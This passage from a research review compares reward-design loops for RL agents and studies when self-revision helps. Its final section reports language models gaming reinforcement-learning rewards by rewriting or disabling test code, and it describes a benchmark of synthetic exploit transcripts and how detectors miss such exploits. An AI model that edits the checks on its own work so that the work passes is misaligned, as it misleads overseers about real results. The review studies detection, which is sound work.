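| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (crossing past lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The loop beat a single attempt on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, and the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Extra training doesn't explain the gap. The probes bring the loop's total to as many as 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000, but the single-attempt functions reached only 57.9% and 54.8% when Wang and colleagues gave them 4,500 episodes too. On LavaGap, though, the agent did best with no shaped reward, and on the hardest tasks no method scored far above zero.

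However, the loop differs from a single attempt in several ways at once. The model gets more tries, sees numbers from a training run, reads a fixed list of common mistakes, and sometimes receives a warning about the current run.

### Removing the names

To separate these, Wang and colleagues ran the loop with parts of the prompt removed. In the barest version, the model received its old code, the success rate, the mean reward, and a request to improve on suboptimal results. A middle version included the fixed list but not the live warnings.

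| What the model receives | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, fixed list and live warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The averages rise at each step, but only some of the differences are statistically significant. The next table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
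|---|---|---|
| List and warnings against numbers only | 29.0 (7.9 to 53.5), p = 0.043 | 75.2 (56.0 to 90.7), p < 0.0001 |
| List against numbers only | 19.0 (−10.6 to 47.9), p = 0.24 | 59.2 (32.1 to 83.5), p = 0.0017 |
| List and warnings against list | 10.0 (−1.8 to 30.3), p = 0.33 | 16.0 (−13.6 to 46.7), p = 0.34 |

The fixed list clearly helps on KeyCorridor, where it accounts for nearly four fifths of the gap between the barest prompt and the full one. On DoorKey-8×8, only the full prompt does better than the numbers alone, and the evidence for that improvement is weak. These p-values are uncorrected, and Holm's correction for the six comparisons would raise 0.043 to about 0.17. Neither task shows a clear benefit from the live warnings.

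The full prompt also beat numbers alone on UnlockPickup, by 24.3% to 6.8% (p = 0.0006). A single attempt reached 15.8% on that task, so Haiku 4.5's three rounds of revision from numbers alone seem to have made the agent worse (p ≈ 0.02 by the same kind of test). On KeyCorridor, success after revising from numbers alone fell to the level reached without shaping, but the single attempts varied too much for the drop to be conclusive.

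### What the fixed list contains

The fixed list has three entries, which do more than name failures. The first is an instruction not to add bonuses on every step. The second is documentation for MiniGrid, the set of grid worlds used here, where action 0 is a left turn, action 2 is a forward move, and the numbers do not stand for directions. The third is design advice that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small and that it is better to track progress by position. The gain from the list is therefore not purely a gain from naming.

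The advice about position may matter a good deal on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to travel between rooms. In a separate test with five seeds, Wang and colleagues removed the short text descriptions of events, such as picking up a key, that reward functions could normally read. Success on KeyCorridor was 86.8% without the descriptions and 55.2% with them. The functions written without them relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model wrote new functions for each condition, but it fits the idea that the list helped by recommending a good design.

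Live warnings also contributed less to the published example of a repair than one might expect. On DoorKey-8×8, Haiku's first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. Wang and colleagues identify the per-step bonus as reward flooding. The table shows the revisions.

| Version | Success in the probe | Main change |
|---|---|---|
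| First | 29% | – |
| Second | 67% | Removes the holding bonus and rewards reaching a new position further to the right |
| Third | 78% | Raises the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5, and adds more exploration bonuses |
| Final | 99% after full training | Removes the continuous exploration bonuses and penalises long periods without movement |

On these figures, no warning should have appeared. The flooding rule requires success below 20%, the weak-shaping rule requires success below 10%, and the probe was too short for the third rule. The model therefore had only the numbers, its own code and the fixed list when it removed the holding bonus. The list includes an instruction not to add bonuses on every step, and the code contained one, so the model could have found the fault by checking the code against the list, without using the log.

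According to the method description, the original prompt also asked for one-time bonuses and advised against continuous rewards. The model included a continuous bonus anyway, then removed it when it reviewed the function. A written warning may work better when the model has a finished function to check than when it is writing one from scratch.

### The seed that live warnings may have rescued

Some evidence favours the live warnings. On one DoorKey-8×8 seed, the agent succeeded in 1% of its last 100 episodes when the model had only the fixed list, and in 100% when it also had the warnings. The two conditions shared their first reward function wherever possible, so both runs may well have started from the same bad reward function.

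That seed accounts for almost all of the difference between the two conditions. The other nine seeds average about 97.2% with the list alone and 97.3% with the warnings added. Wang and colleagues call the case suggestive but not conclusive. The model's output varies from one call to the next, so another attempt without warnings might also have repaired the function. Repeating the revisions from that first function twenty times with the warnings and twenty times without them would show whether the warnings made the difference.

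On KeyCorridor, the full prompt's result varies widely between runs. Four smaller reruns of the same loop, with three to five seeds each, averaged 71%, 55.2%, 53.2% and 40%. The last three are below the 70.7% that the fixed list reached without warnings, so if any of them had been the main result, the live warnings would have appeared to do harm. The fixed list's result might vary just as much on a rerun, so it is not known which of the two conditions performs better.

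### Giving the one-shot designer the same list

If the list accounts for most of the benefit, the model should be able to use it before any training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fuller prompt that documents every observation code, action number and available field, and adds a set of checks against the known mistakes. The single attempt and the loop both received this prompt. Within each pair, the loop started from the single attempt's reward function and used the same training seed, so its only advantage was that it could revise the function.

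They ran ten pairs on each task with three models: Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Task | Single attempt with list | After revision | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
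| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Haiku, the fuller prompt alone, with no log, raised the single-attempt score by about 21 points on both tasks compared with the basic prompt, but single attempts vary too much to establish those increases. With the fuller prompt, the loop's 55.5-point advantage over a single attempt on KeyCorridor disappeared. Some of that advantage probably came from documentation, because every function in the comparison that the models wrote under the fuller prompt used the interface correctly, even before the first training run.

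The lack of significant results is weaker evidence against revision than it sounds, especially for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor. Revision improved four of its ten runs and left the other six unchanged. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With four nonzero differences, all in the same direction, it is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, or 0.75 after multiplying by six to correct for the six tests. Larger improvements in those four runs would not have lowered it. For a significant result, at least eight of the ten runs would have had to improve, which was hardly possible when so many first attempts were already near 100%.

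So Opus 5 may well have gained from revision on KeyCorridor, and its interval excludes zero. Revising also seemed to carry little risk. Only two of its 20 runs met the loop's condition for stopping early, so the other 18 went through all three revisions, including on functions that already worked, yet the final averages were 99.9% on both tasks. Haiku's revisions on KeyCorridor were far less reliable. A more capable model may be better at leaving a good reward function alone, but two tasks with ten runs each are too few to establish that.

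Five of the six averages rose, and the mean change across all six was a gain of 8.3 points. Even if more seeds confirmed a gain of that size, it would not show that the models had read the logs well, because revision also lets a model recheck its code, and a careful recheck could find a mistake without any training results. The controls vary the list and the warnings but always include the numbers. The experiment still needs a control with the list but without the numbers or, better, with numbers from another run. If a model did just as well with the wrong log, it could not have been relying on the right one. The queries for all three models cost an estimated $9.49 in total, so this test would be cheap apart from training the agents.

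### More attempts instead of a diagnosis

An alternative use of the same training budget is to write several reward functions and keep the best. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three independently, ran a 500-episode probe on each, and fully trained an agent on the best one. The success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. The full loop matched the UnlockPickup rate and had higher averages on the other two tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.51 on DoorKey-8×8 and 0.106 on KeyCorridor).

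The selection results are fairly close to what three independent draws would achieve without any diagnosis. Suppose that each function either always works or never does, and that the probe always picks a working one if there is one. If 58.3% of functions work on DoorKey-8×8, the best of three will work with probability 1 − 0.417³, or about 93%, which is almost exactly what selection achieved. The same calculation gives 67% for KeyCorridor.

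The loop can't benefit as much from selection, because its full training uses the latest function even when an earlier one did better in the probe. Its high average on DoorKey-8×8 therefore suggests that the last revision tends to be better than a fresh attempt with the basic prompt. The fixed list could also explain that improvement.

A stronger control combined selection with revision. Haiku received the fuller prompt and wrote two independent candidates. A program kept the one with the better task success and return, Haiku wrote two revisions of it using the numbers, and the program chose the best function for full training. Haiku saw the list of known mistakes but no live warnings. The control used the loop's maximum number of calls and, with 375 episodes per probe, its maximum total of 4,500 episodes.

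This control averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the loop with warnings. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.150 and p = 0.336), so the two methods are best regarded as equally good here. If live warnings were essential to good revisions, the control, which had none, should have done worse. For a designer limited to four calls, choosing between candidates by their success rate seems at least as useful as using a program to label the failure.

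### Names that add information

A warning computed from two averages can't distinguish failures that have the same averages. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue that Eureka's statistics can look identical for different kinds of failure. Their own system, RDA, looks at the behaviour before naming the failure.

RDA uses a vision-language model to split the instruction into subtasks, and each reward function has a term for every subtask. After training, the vision-language model uses videos of several episodes to score each subtask from 0 to 1, and it writes a reason for each score. The model then uses a summary of the faults that recur across episodes to revise the list of subtasks and the reward code.

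In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward function produced a robot that threw the package there. This counts as a success, so a rule based on reward and success rate would not have flagged it. A summary that describes the robot as throwing the package instead of pushing it gently gives the model information that the reward and success rate may not contain. In Lee and colleagues' illustrative example, the revised subtasks then specify contact with both hands and a gentle push.

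On 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, RDA's success rates were competitive with Eureka's, though lower on some. Only RDA solved the hardest tabletop task, plugging in a charger. Its main improvement was in how closely the behaviour followed the instructions, as judged by a vision-language model based on GPT-4.1. But RDA also selects its reward functions by a similar measure, a vision-language model's scores, while Eureka selects by task success. Each system would be expected to do well on the measure it selects by, even if the written descriptions of failures contributed nothing. A fairer test of the descriptions would keep RDA's selection by visual score and give the model the subtask scores with and without the reasons for them.

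## False alarms and revisions that make things worse

Sun and colleagues compared CARD's results after one, two and three revisions on nine robot tasks. The third revision significantly improved performance on only two tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping a puck into a hole. It considerably lowered performance on two others, pressing a handle sideways and turning on a tap, and made little difference on the remaining five.

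They hypothesize that once the model has written a well-shaped reward function, further refinement may introduce unwanted changes. This is plausible, because CARD always prompts the model for "a new, improved reward function" and never gives it the option to keep the current one. They recommend more revisions for hard tasks and fewer for easy ones.

The two declines don't show whether the model notices negative optimisation, because the experiment stopped before the model could see a log from the worse function. Even if it had noticed then, the worse function would already have been used for a training run. A model could avoid the harm by recognising that the current function already works before changing it. On these two tasks, the model either didn't recognise this or changed the function anyway because the prompt required a change.

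If a late revision were as likely to help as to harm, we would also expect about two improvements and two declines. With five training seeds, the declines are unlikely to be due to bad luck in training, but each task probably had only one dialogue with the designer.

### When another revision is likely to do harm

Researchers have studied a similar problem in question answering, where right and wrong answers are easy to count. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without any new information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts early criticism from Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that language models frequently failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way, and Kamoi and colleagues (2024), who argued that the literature often overstated the benefits. A reward designer has more information, because it receives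 training results, but it also has to judge whether to leave its work alone.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured the effect of revision in 29 open-weight models. Suppose that a model gets a share a of its answers right at first. Revision then spoils a share h of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)r − ah,

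so revision does harm on balance when a is greater than r/(r + h). The table applies this to Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length, on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

| | Corr2Cause | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 64.2% | 92.5% |
| Right answers spoiled | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| Change in accuracy | +7.3 points | −0.3 points |

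The model was about equally good at revising on both benchmarks. Revision slightly lowered its score in arithmetic but raised it on the other benchmark because it had far fewer arithmetic mistakes to repair. On GSM8K, about half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so it might do better with a higher limit. The same effect would explain Sun and colleagues' hypothesis. As a reward function improves, it has fewer flaws to repair and more good parts that a revision could spoil, so revision can become harmful even if the model revises as well as before.

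Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. Even when revision raises accuracy a lot, it can introduce many errors. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K but changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Some reasoning models made this mistake much less often, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which gained 11.2 points on Corr2Cause and lost only 3.3% of its correct answers.

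Stav and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that self-correction significantly improved the average results of five models on every benchmark. Revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong on logic puzzles where a model can check an answer by substituting it into a formula, compared with up to 13.25% on other reasoning and knowledge questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the strongest models they tested, improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning problems, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

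A model can check the action numbers in a reward function against the documentation, but finding out whether an agent will exploit a bonus usually takes a training run.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, revised too often when Stav and colleagues tested it on Codenames, a word-association game. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It doesn't always over-revise, since it spoiled none of its right answers on the logic puzzles. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or task needs adjusting, though CARD has a 100% revision rate by design.

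The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same answers to yes-or-no reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral one. As instructions to switch answers became more forceful, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. This suggests caution about CARD's tip that the model "must rewrite the entire reward function", though there is little to lose by rewriting a reward function that has produced no successes.

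Letting a model keep its answer can lead to the opposite problem, too few revisions. When Zhang let OLMo-3-7B keep or change its arithmetic answers, it chose to keep 869 of them, and the program kept another 432 by default. The number of right answers stayed at 533 out of 1,319. A designer allowed to answer "nothing is wrong" might likewise say so every time.

### Warnings about reward functions that work

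A false alarm gives the model a reason to change code that it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues' rule for detecting reward hacking triggers a warning when the mean reward is high but few episodes succeed, which can also happen partway through healthy learning. For example, one of Haiku 4.5's functions for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that had learned only these two steps would earn about 1.0 per episode, enough to trigger the warning. Yet agents trained on this function reached 78% success within a 500-episode probe.

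Wang and colleagues removed the warning rules one at a time and reran the loop with three seeds to see how much each rule mattered. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | All rules | No reward-hacking rule | No weak-shaping rule | No plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

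Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, but the rise could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that false alarms had led the model to damage good reward functions. Removing the plateau rule, which can't trigger in a 500-episode probe, lowered success on the same task from 71% to 18%. That 53-point drop must be due to chance, and it is much larger than the 29-point rise. A single bad run with the reward-hacking rule in place could account for the rise, since two runs at 100% and one at 13% average 71%.

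The experiments with different thresholds also leave it unclear whether false alarms did the damage. Raising the reward level that triggers the warning should produce fewer false alarms. If false alarms were the problem on KeyCorridor, success should have risen, but it fell from 74.0% at a threshold of 0.3 to 53.2% at 0.5 and 48.2% at 1.0. On DoorKey-8×8 it rose from 80.0% to 94.2% and 98.6%. All these differences could easily be chance, because three settings of the plateau rule gave 100.0%, 53.2% and 68.8% on KeyCorridor even though the rule was inactive and its setting should have had no effect.

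Wang and colleagues kept the reward-hacking rule, partly as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, although their figures show slightly higher success there without it. Counting the false alarms directly would be more informative. Someone could train agents on every reward function that triggered a warning, without revising it, for the full 3,000 episodes and see how many succeed. This should be fairly easy because the researchers released the generated functions and logs.

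### A warning in every round

The clearest false alarms came from two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). Neither task has a success condition, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. Mean rewards were around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. The program therefore reported "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" in every round. Wang and colleagues found that the model responded by removing useful reward terms.

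The program issued the warning by mistake, but the model also failed to flag the error. A success rate of zero is uninformative when the task can't be completed. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong warning labels may lead a model to overcorrect. They don't report whether a stronger model would have flagged the error.

They then replaced the success-based rules on these tasks with two rules that compare the average return in the two halves of the probe. The program reports a decline if the second half's average is below 90% of the first's, and stagnation if the two differ by less than 5%. They also gave the model advice specific to running tasks. The table shows the average return after 1,000 episodes of final training.

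| | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping (the simulator's standard reward) | 1,864 | 453 |
| Single attempt | 2,190 | 485 |
| Loop with false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
| Loop with return trends | 2,215 | 472 |

The false warnings stopped, but performance did not clearly improve. On Hopper, the loop with false alarms had the highest average return, though all these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The evidence that false alarms did harm therefore comes from the code that the model removed, not from the returns.

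Wang and colleagues also trained agents on Hopper without shaping for 1,600 episodes, the same total as the loop uses when its probe agents are included. These agents reached 882, compared with 525 for the loop with false alarms. The loop discards its probe agents and trains the final one for only 1,000 episodes, so this gap doesn't measure the harm done by the false alarms. Agents trained without shaping for 1,000 episodes reached just 453. On Hopper, then, the extra 600 episodes helped far more when used for training than when used to get feedback.

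The rules about the return remove the false alarms, but they also miss most exploitation, because an agent's return usually rises when it exploits a reward function, and a rising return triggers no warning. The published formula also fails when returns are negative, as they can be early in training if the penalty for effort exceeds the reward for speed. It would count an improvement from −100 to −95 as a decline, because −95 is below −90, which is 90% of −100.

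### Longer probes and noisy scores

A longer probe gives a slow learner time to succeed before anyone judges its reward function. Wang and colleagues tried three probe lengths, again with three seeds for each.

| Task | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

Full training always starts from scratch, so longer probes can help only by improving the decisions made before it. They may give the model more reliable numbers. They may let more functions reach the 95% success rate at which the loop stops, which protects working code from further revision. The DoorKey result for 300 episodes comes from one complete failure among three runs. The KeyCorridor result needs more seeds, because success on that task ranged from 18% to 100% when Wang and colleagues changed only an inactive rule.

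Even a long probe can mislead if the same reward function gives very different results from one training run to the next. To separate the effect of the code from the effect of training, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five reward functions and five training seeds. An earlier method, which varied one factor while fixing the other at a single seed, had given impossible shares of variance of up to 440%. The table shows how much of the variance each source explains, with 95% intervals.

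| Task | Reward code | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66 to 100) | 0% (0 to 13) | 4% (0 to 26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0 to 90) | 0% (0 to 51) | 50% (6 to 94) |
| Hopper | 7% (0 to 63) | 30% (0 to 81) | 63% (13 to 93) |

The remaining variation includes cases where a function suits some seeds better than others, and other chance variation. One run per combination is not enough to separate the two.

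These shares indicate how much a worse score says about a revision. Suppose that someone trains one agent on each of two reward functions, and that the quality of the functions and the noise both follow normal distributions. If the code explains a share ρ of the variance, the function with the lower score really is the worse one with probability

½ + arcsin(√ρ)/π.

This gives about 94% for DoorKey-8×8, 75% for KeyCorridor and 59% for Hopper, though the interval for Hopper runs from 50% to 79%. Attributing every drop in Hopper's score to the latest revision would therefore be wrong about four times in ten. A harmful revision probably also does less damage on Hopper, since the choice of reward function makes less difference there.

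### Safeguards that don't depend on the model noticing

The simplest safeguard is to store each reward function with its success rate and return the highest scorer at the end, as Eureka does. CARD and the loop by Wang and colleagues return the latest version instead. Wang and colleagues' loop already measures success for every version except the last, so it would need only one more probe of 500 episodes, which would add about 11% to the maximum training budget.

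Rolling back also keeps a bad revision from carrying into the next round. If a revision scores worse than the version before it, the program discards it and asks the model to revise the earlier code again. The program has to compare success rates, since returns aren't comparable across versions. If CARD had done this on the handle and tap tasks, it could have undone the third revision without the model having to identify the problem.

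Noise limits both methods, because a mediocre function may get the highest score through a lucky run. Under the same assumptions as before, running each function once and choosing the one with the highest score gives √ρ times the improvement that perfect knowledge of the functions would give. That is about 98% of the improvement on DoorKey-8×8 but only 27% on Hopper.

Averaging over repeated seeds reduces the noise, but the number of runs needed rises quickly with the accuracy required. On Hopper, identifying the worse of two functions three times out of four would take about 13 training runs per version, and being right nine times out of ten would take about 120. When training is this noisy, stopping revisions and using the budget for training may be more sensible, as the result of 882 suggests.

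A program could also decide beforehand whether a revision is worth attempting. Zhang tested classifiers that predict this from a model's first answer, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the classifier recommended it raised accuracy to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, always revising would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't show that the test data were always independent.

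### Testing rewards on copies of the same agent

RHyVE, the system by Wu and colleagues, decides which reward to use and when by briefly testing each candidate reward on its own copy of a partly trained agent. The copies start with the same abilities and experience, which removes much of the noise that comes from training separate agents from scratch.

The program repeats the comparison and accepts the result only if the same candidate wins at least 75% of the time and its lead is reliably above a small minimum. If one reward wins consistently, the program uses it throughout. If one wins early and another later, it switches between them. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch. With M checkpoints, K candidates and L training updates per copy, the extra computation grows with M × K × L, so the method suits small sets of candidates, and most experiments used three.

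On a cabinet-opening task, Wu and colleagues ran these comparisons at four checkpoints, with four training lengths for the copies. Only five of the 16 combinations passed the test, and none passed at the earliest or latest checkpoint. At the third checkpoint, one candidate won the short comparisons and another won the longest, and both results passed. A candidate that reliably wins over a short training period may therefore not be the best choice for a longer one.

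The 75% requirement is also fairly weak. The reported percentages appear to come from four repeats per comparison. With three equally good candidates, one of them would win at least three of four repeats by chance a third of the time, so screening out chance wins depends largely on the requirement on the size of the lead.

The main experiment compared training directly on a reward close to the task with training on an easier, denser reward for a warm-up of 50 before switching. Each figure is an average over eight seeds.

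| Method | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training to match the cost of testing | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up of 50, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up of 100, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training accounts for most of the difference in peak success, but it doesn't prevent the later collapse. The schedule peaked higher than direct training on only five of the eight seeds, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.305). The published comparisons start at checkpoint 500. If the warm-up uses the same units, those comparisons can't have determined when to switch.

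Wu and colleagues also tested rewards written by language models. The warm-up of 50 raised average peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. To avoid choosing schedules in hindsight, they selected them on some seeds and tested them on five others. The result was 0.800 for the first set. For the second, they report 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another.

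Wu and colleagues tried three simple programs that frequently chose between rewards during training based on recent results. Their average peak success was between 0.051 and 0.113, below the 0.215 from using the task reward throughout. A designer that revises its reward function after every disappointing log may likewise do worse than one that leaves it unchanged.

RHyVE compares existing candidates, but the same method could test a revision. A program could copy the current agent, train some copies on the old reward code and others on the new, and keep the old code unless the new version clearly wins. This would directly test for negative optimisation with a fraction of the training a full run needs. It could still miss an exploit that takes a long time to discover, and it would probably reveal little before the agent had begun to succeed. On a cube-stacking task, none of Wu and colleagues'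 methods reached meaningful success, so the results gave no basis for choosing between the rewards.

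## Detecting exploitation in the training of language models themselves

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on programming and mathematics problems that a program can grade. The agent is then the language model, and an episode is either one answer or a long session in which the model edits files and runs commands. In programming, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The model can exploit this reward by writing code that works only for the tested cases, or by changing the grading program.

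When a language model is being trained, the episode record is readable text, so a second language model can check it for exploitation without having to interpret coordinates or rotations. A line of code that disables a test is strong evidence of exploitation by itself.

The success rate, however, is less reliable here than it was in robotics. A robot's environment can check whether a drawer is open independently of the reward function. In a coding task, the same tests often supply both the reward and the success rate, so a model that edits the grader raises both to 100%, and comparing them doesn't reveal the exploit. A protected copy of the tests would expose the edited grader, but detecting code written to fit those particular tests takes new tests or a careful reading of the code.

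### Detection accuracy in the TRACE benchmark

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, measured how well language models detect exploitation by reading transcripts of coding sessions. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts, averaging 26 turns each. Exploitation occurs in 268, and the other 249 are benign.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, which do not come from real training runs, using a list of 54 kinds of exploit and instructions to make each one subtle. The benign transcripts avoid a particular exploit but take some thought to recognize as benign. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%, and the benchmark leaves out the rest.

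OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the best detector, with a score of 45% when it judged transcripts singly and 63% when it judged them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe the higher figure as the share of exploits detected, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged transcripts that really contain an exploit, with recall R, the share of exploits that the detector flags:

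F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

"Macro" normally means that the score averages the F1 for exploited transcripts and the F1 for benign ones. On a set this evenly balanced, flipping a coin would score about 50%, so 45% is very poor. A detector that scored 45% with no false alarms would have caught only about 13% of the exploits, or 29% if the score covers only the exploited class. With a score of 63%, it would have caught about 35%, or 46% if the score covers only that class.

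The detectors seem to have missed exploits far more often than they raised false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but extremely poor recall when judging single transcripts. In an analysis of agreement between detectors, they unanimously flagged only 3.5% of benign transcripts as exploits. The three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, so a majority vote among them would add little.

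These were leading models in January 2026, and later ones may do better. Some of the labels are also debatable. The engineers' agreement on whether a transcript contained an exploit had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Naming the exploit

TRACE also tests a form of diagnosis. When a detector flags a transcript, it must describe the exploit without having seen the list of 54 kinds of exploit. Another language model compares the description with the correct label. Because that model sees the label in advance, it could accept vague descriptions too readily.

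Detectors did fairly well on exploits that leave clear marks in the code, such as modified tests, with match scores between 0.6 and 0.95. Scores were only between 0 and 0.4 when the detector had to judge whether an action was legitimate in context, as with leaked information or misused tools. The overall match score is less clear, because Deshpande and colleagues report 61% for GPT-5.2 on single transcripts but also report that all models scored between 35% and 41% in the same setting.

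They read 34 random transcripts for each model to see where the reasoning went wrong. Detectors often cleared a transcript because the user in it had accepted the work, although the user might not have noticed the exploit. Detectors also tended to treat a degenerate solution as bad engineering rather than an exploit. This distinction is hard even for people, since the same hardcoded value might be a placeholder or a way to pass a test. When detectors were correct, they had usually quoted the suspicious code, worked out what it would do when run, and compared it with a legitimate alternative.

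### Comparing transcripts in groups

Detectors did better when they judged transcripts in groups than when they judged them one at a time. GPT-5.2 gained 18 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 with groups of ten. Most of the improvement came from increasing the group size from one transcript to five. Detectors named exploits more accurately when benign transcripts made up 90% of the group than when they made up 25%.

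This is decent evidence that comparison helps, but the reason is unclear. The groups appear to mix unrelated tasks, so the detector probably could not compare two solutions to the same problem. It may have used the benign transcripts as examples of ordinary work. Alternatively, looking for outliers in a batch may bias the detector toward flagging some, which would especially help a model that flags as rarely as Claude Opus 4.5. Testing groups without any exploits would distinguish these explanations, because a detector that merely flags more would raise false alarms on them. F1 also depends on the proportion of exploits, so some of the gain may come from a different proportion in the groups.

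Real training could supply better groups of answers to compare. Many coding runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that earn more reward than the group's average. Since training already generates these answers, a detector could read all the answers to one problem together without any extra sampling. An answer that passes the tests in three lines when the others need forty would stand out.

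A model can use a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reading the transcript may not reveal it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a different method, also called TRACE, which measures how much reasoning effort an answer took, because a shortcut should take less effort than a real solution. The method worked on mathematics and coding tasks, with loopholes both in the prompt and in the reward model. Grouping answers by their effort scores also helped to uncover previously unknown loopholes.

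### When a training log becomes informative

How soon a detector could notice exploitation depends on when the exploitation first appears. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, through training on programming problems from the website LeetCode. An answer earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models were allowed to rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs, each of which used a different random seed.

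| Training steps | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Many answers rewrite the tests, but the model's own code fails the new versions | Low |
| 10 to 25 | The model mostly tries to solve the problems, and usually fails | Low |
| From 25 | The model rewrites the tests so that any code passes | High |

The transcripts show the model trying to exploit the reward from the first step, long before these attempts show up in the reward. In this first phase, the attempts gain almost nothing, so a program that compares reward with success would find nothing wrong. They aren't yet reward hacking by the definition used here, since the reward hasn't risen. But someone who read a few dozen answers would see the loophole and could close it.

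The second phase could easily mislead a reader, because the attempts decline even though no one has fixed the problem. If the log ended at step 20, the model would appear to have tried something improper and given it up. The reward climbs from step 25, which looks like rapid learning unless someone also runs the original tests.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to exploitation to models earning too little reward from honest answers. Phi-4-mini solved only 15.2% of test problems even when trained without access to the tests. At that rate, an honest answer that compiles earns about 0.5 + 3 × 0.152 ≈ 0.96 on average, while successfully rewriting the tests earns 3.5. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did go back. In another experiment, they limited how many correct answers could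 count towards each update, and lower limits made the exploitation start earlier in both models.

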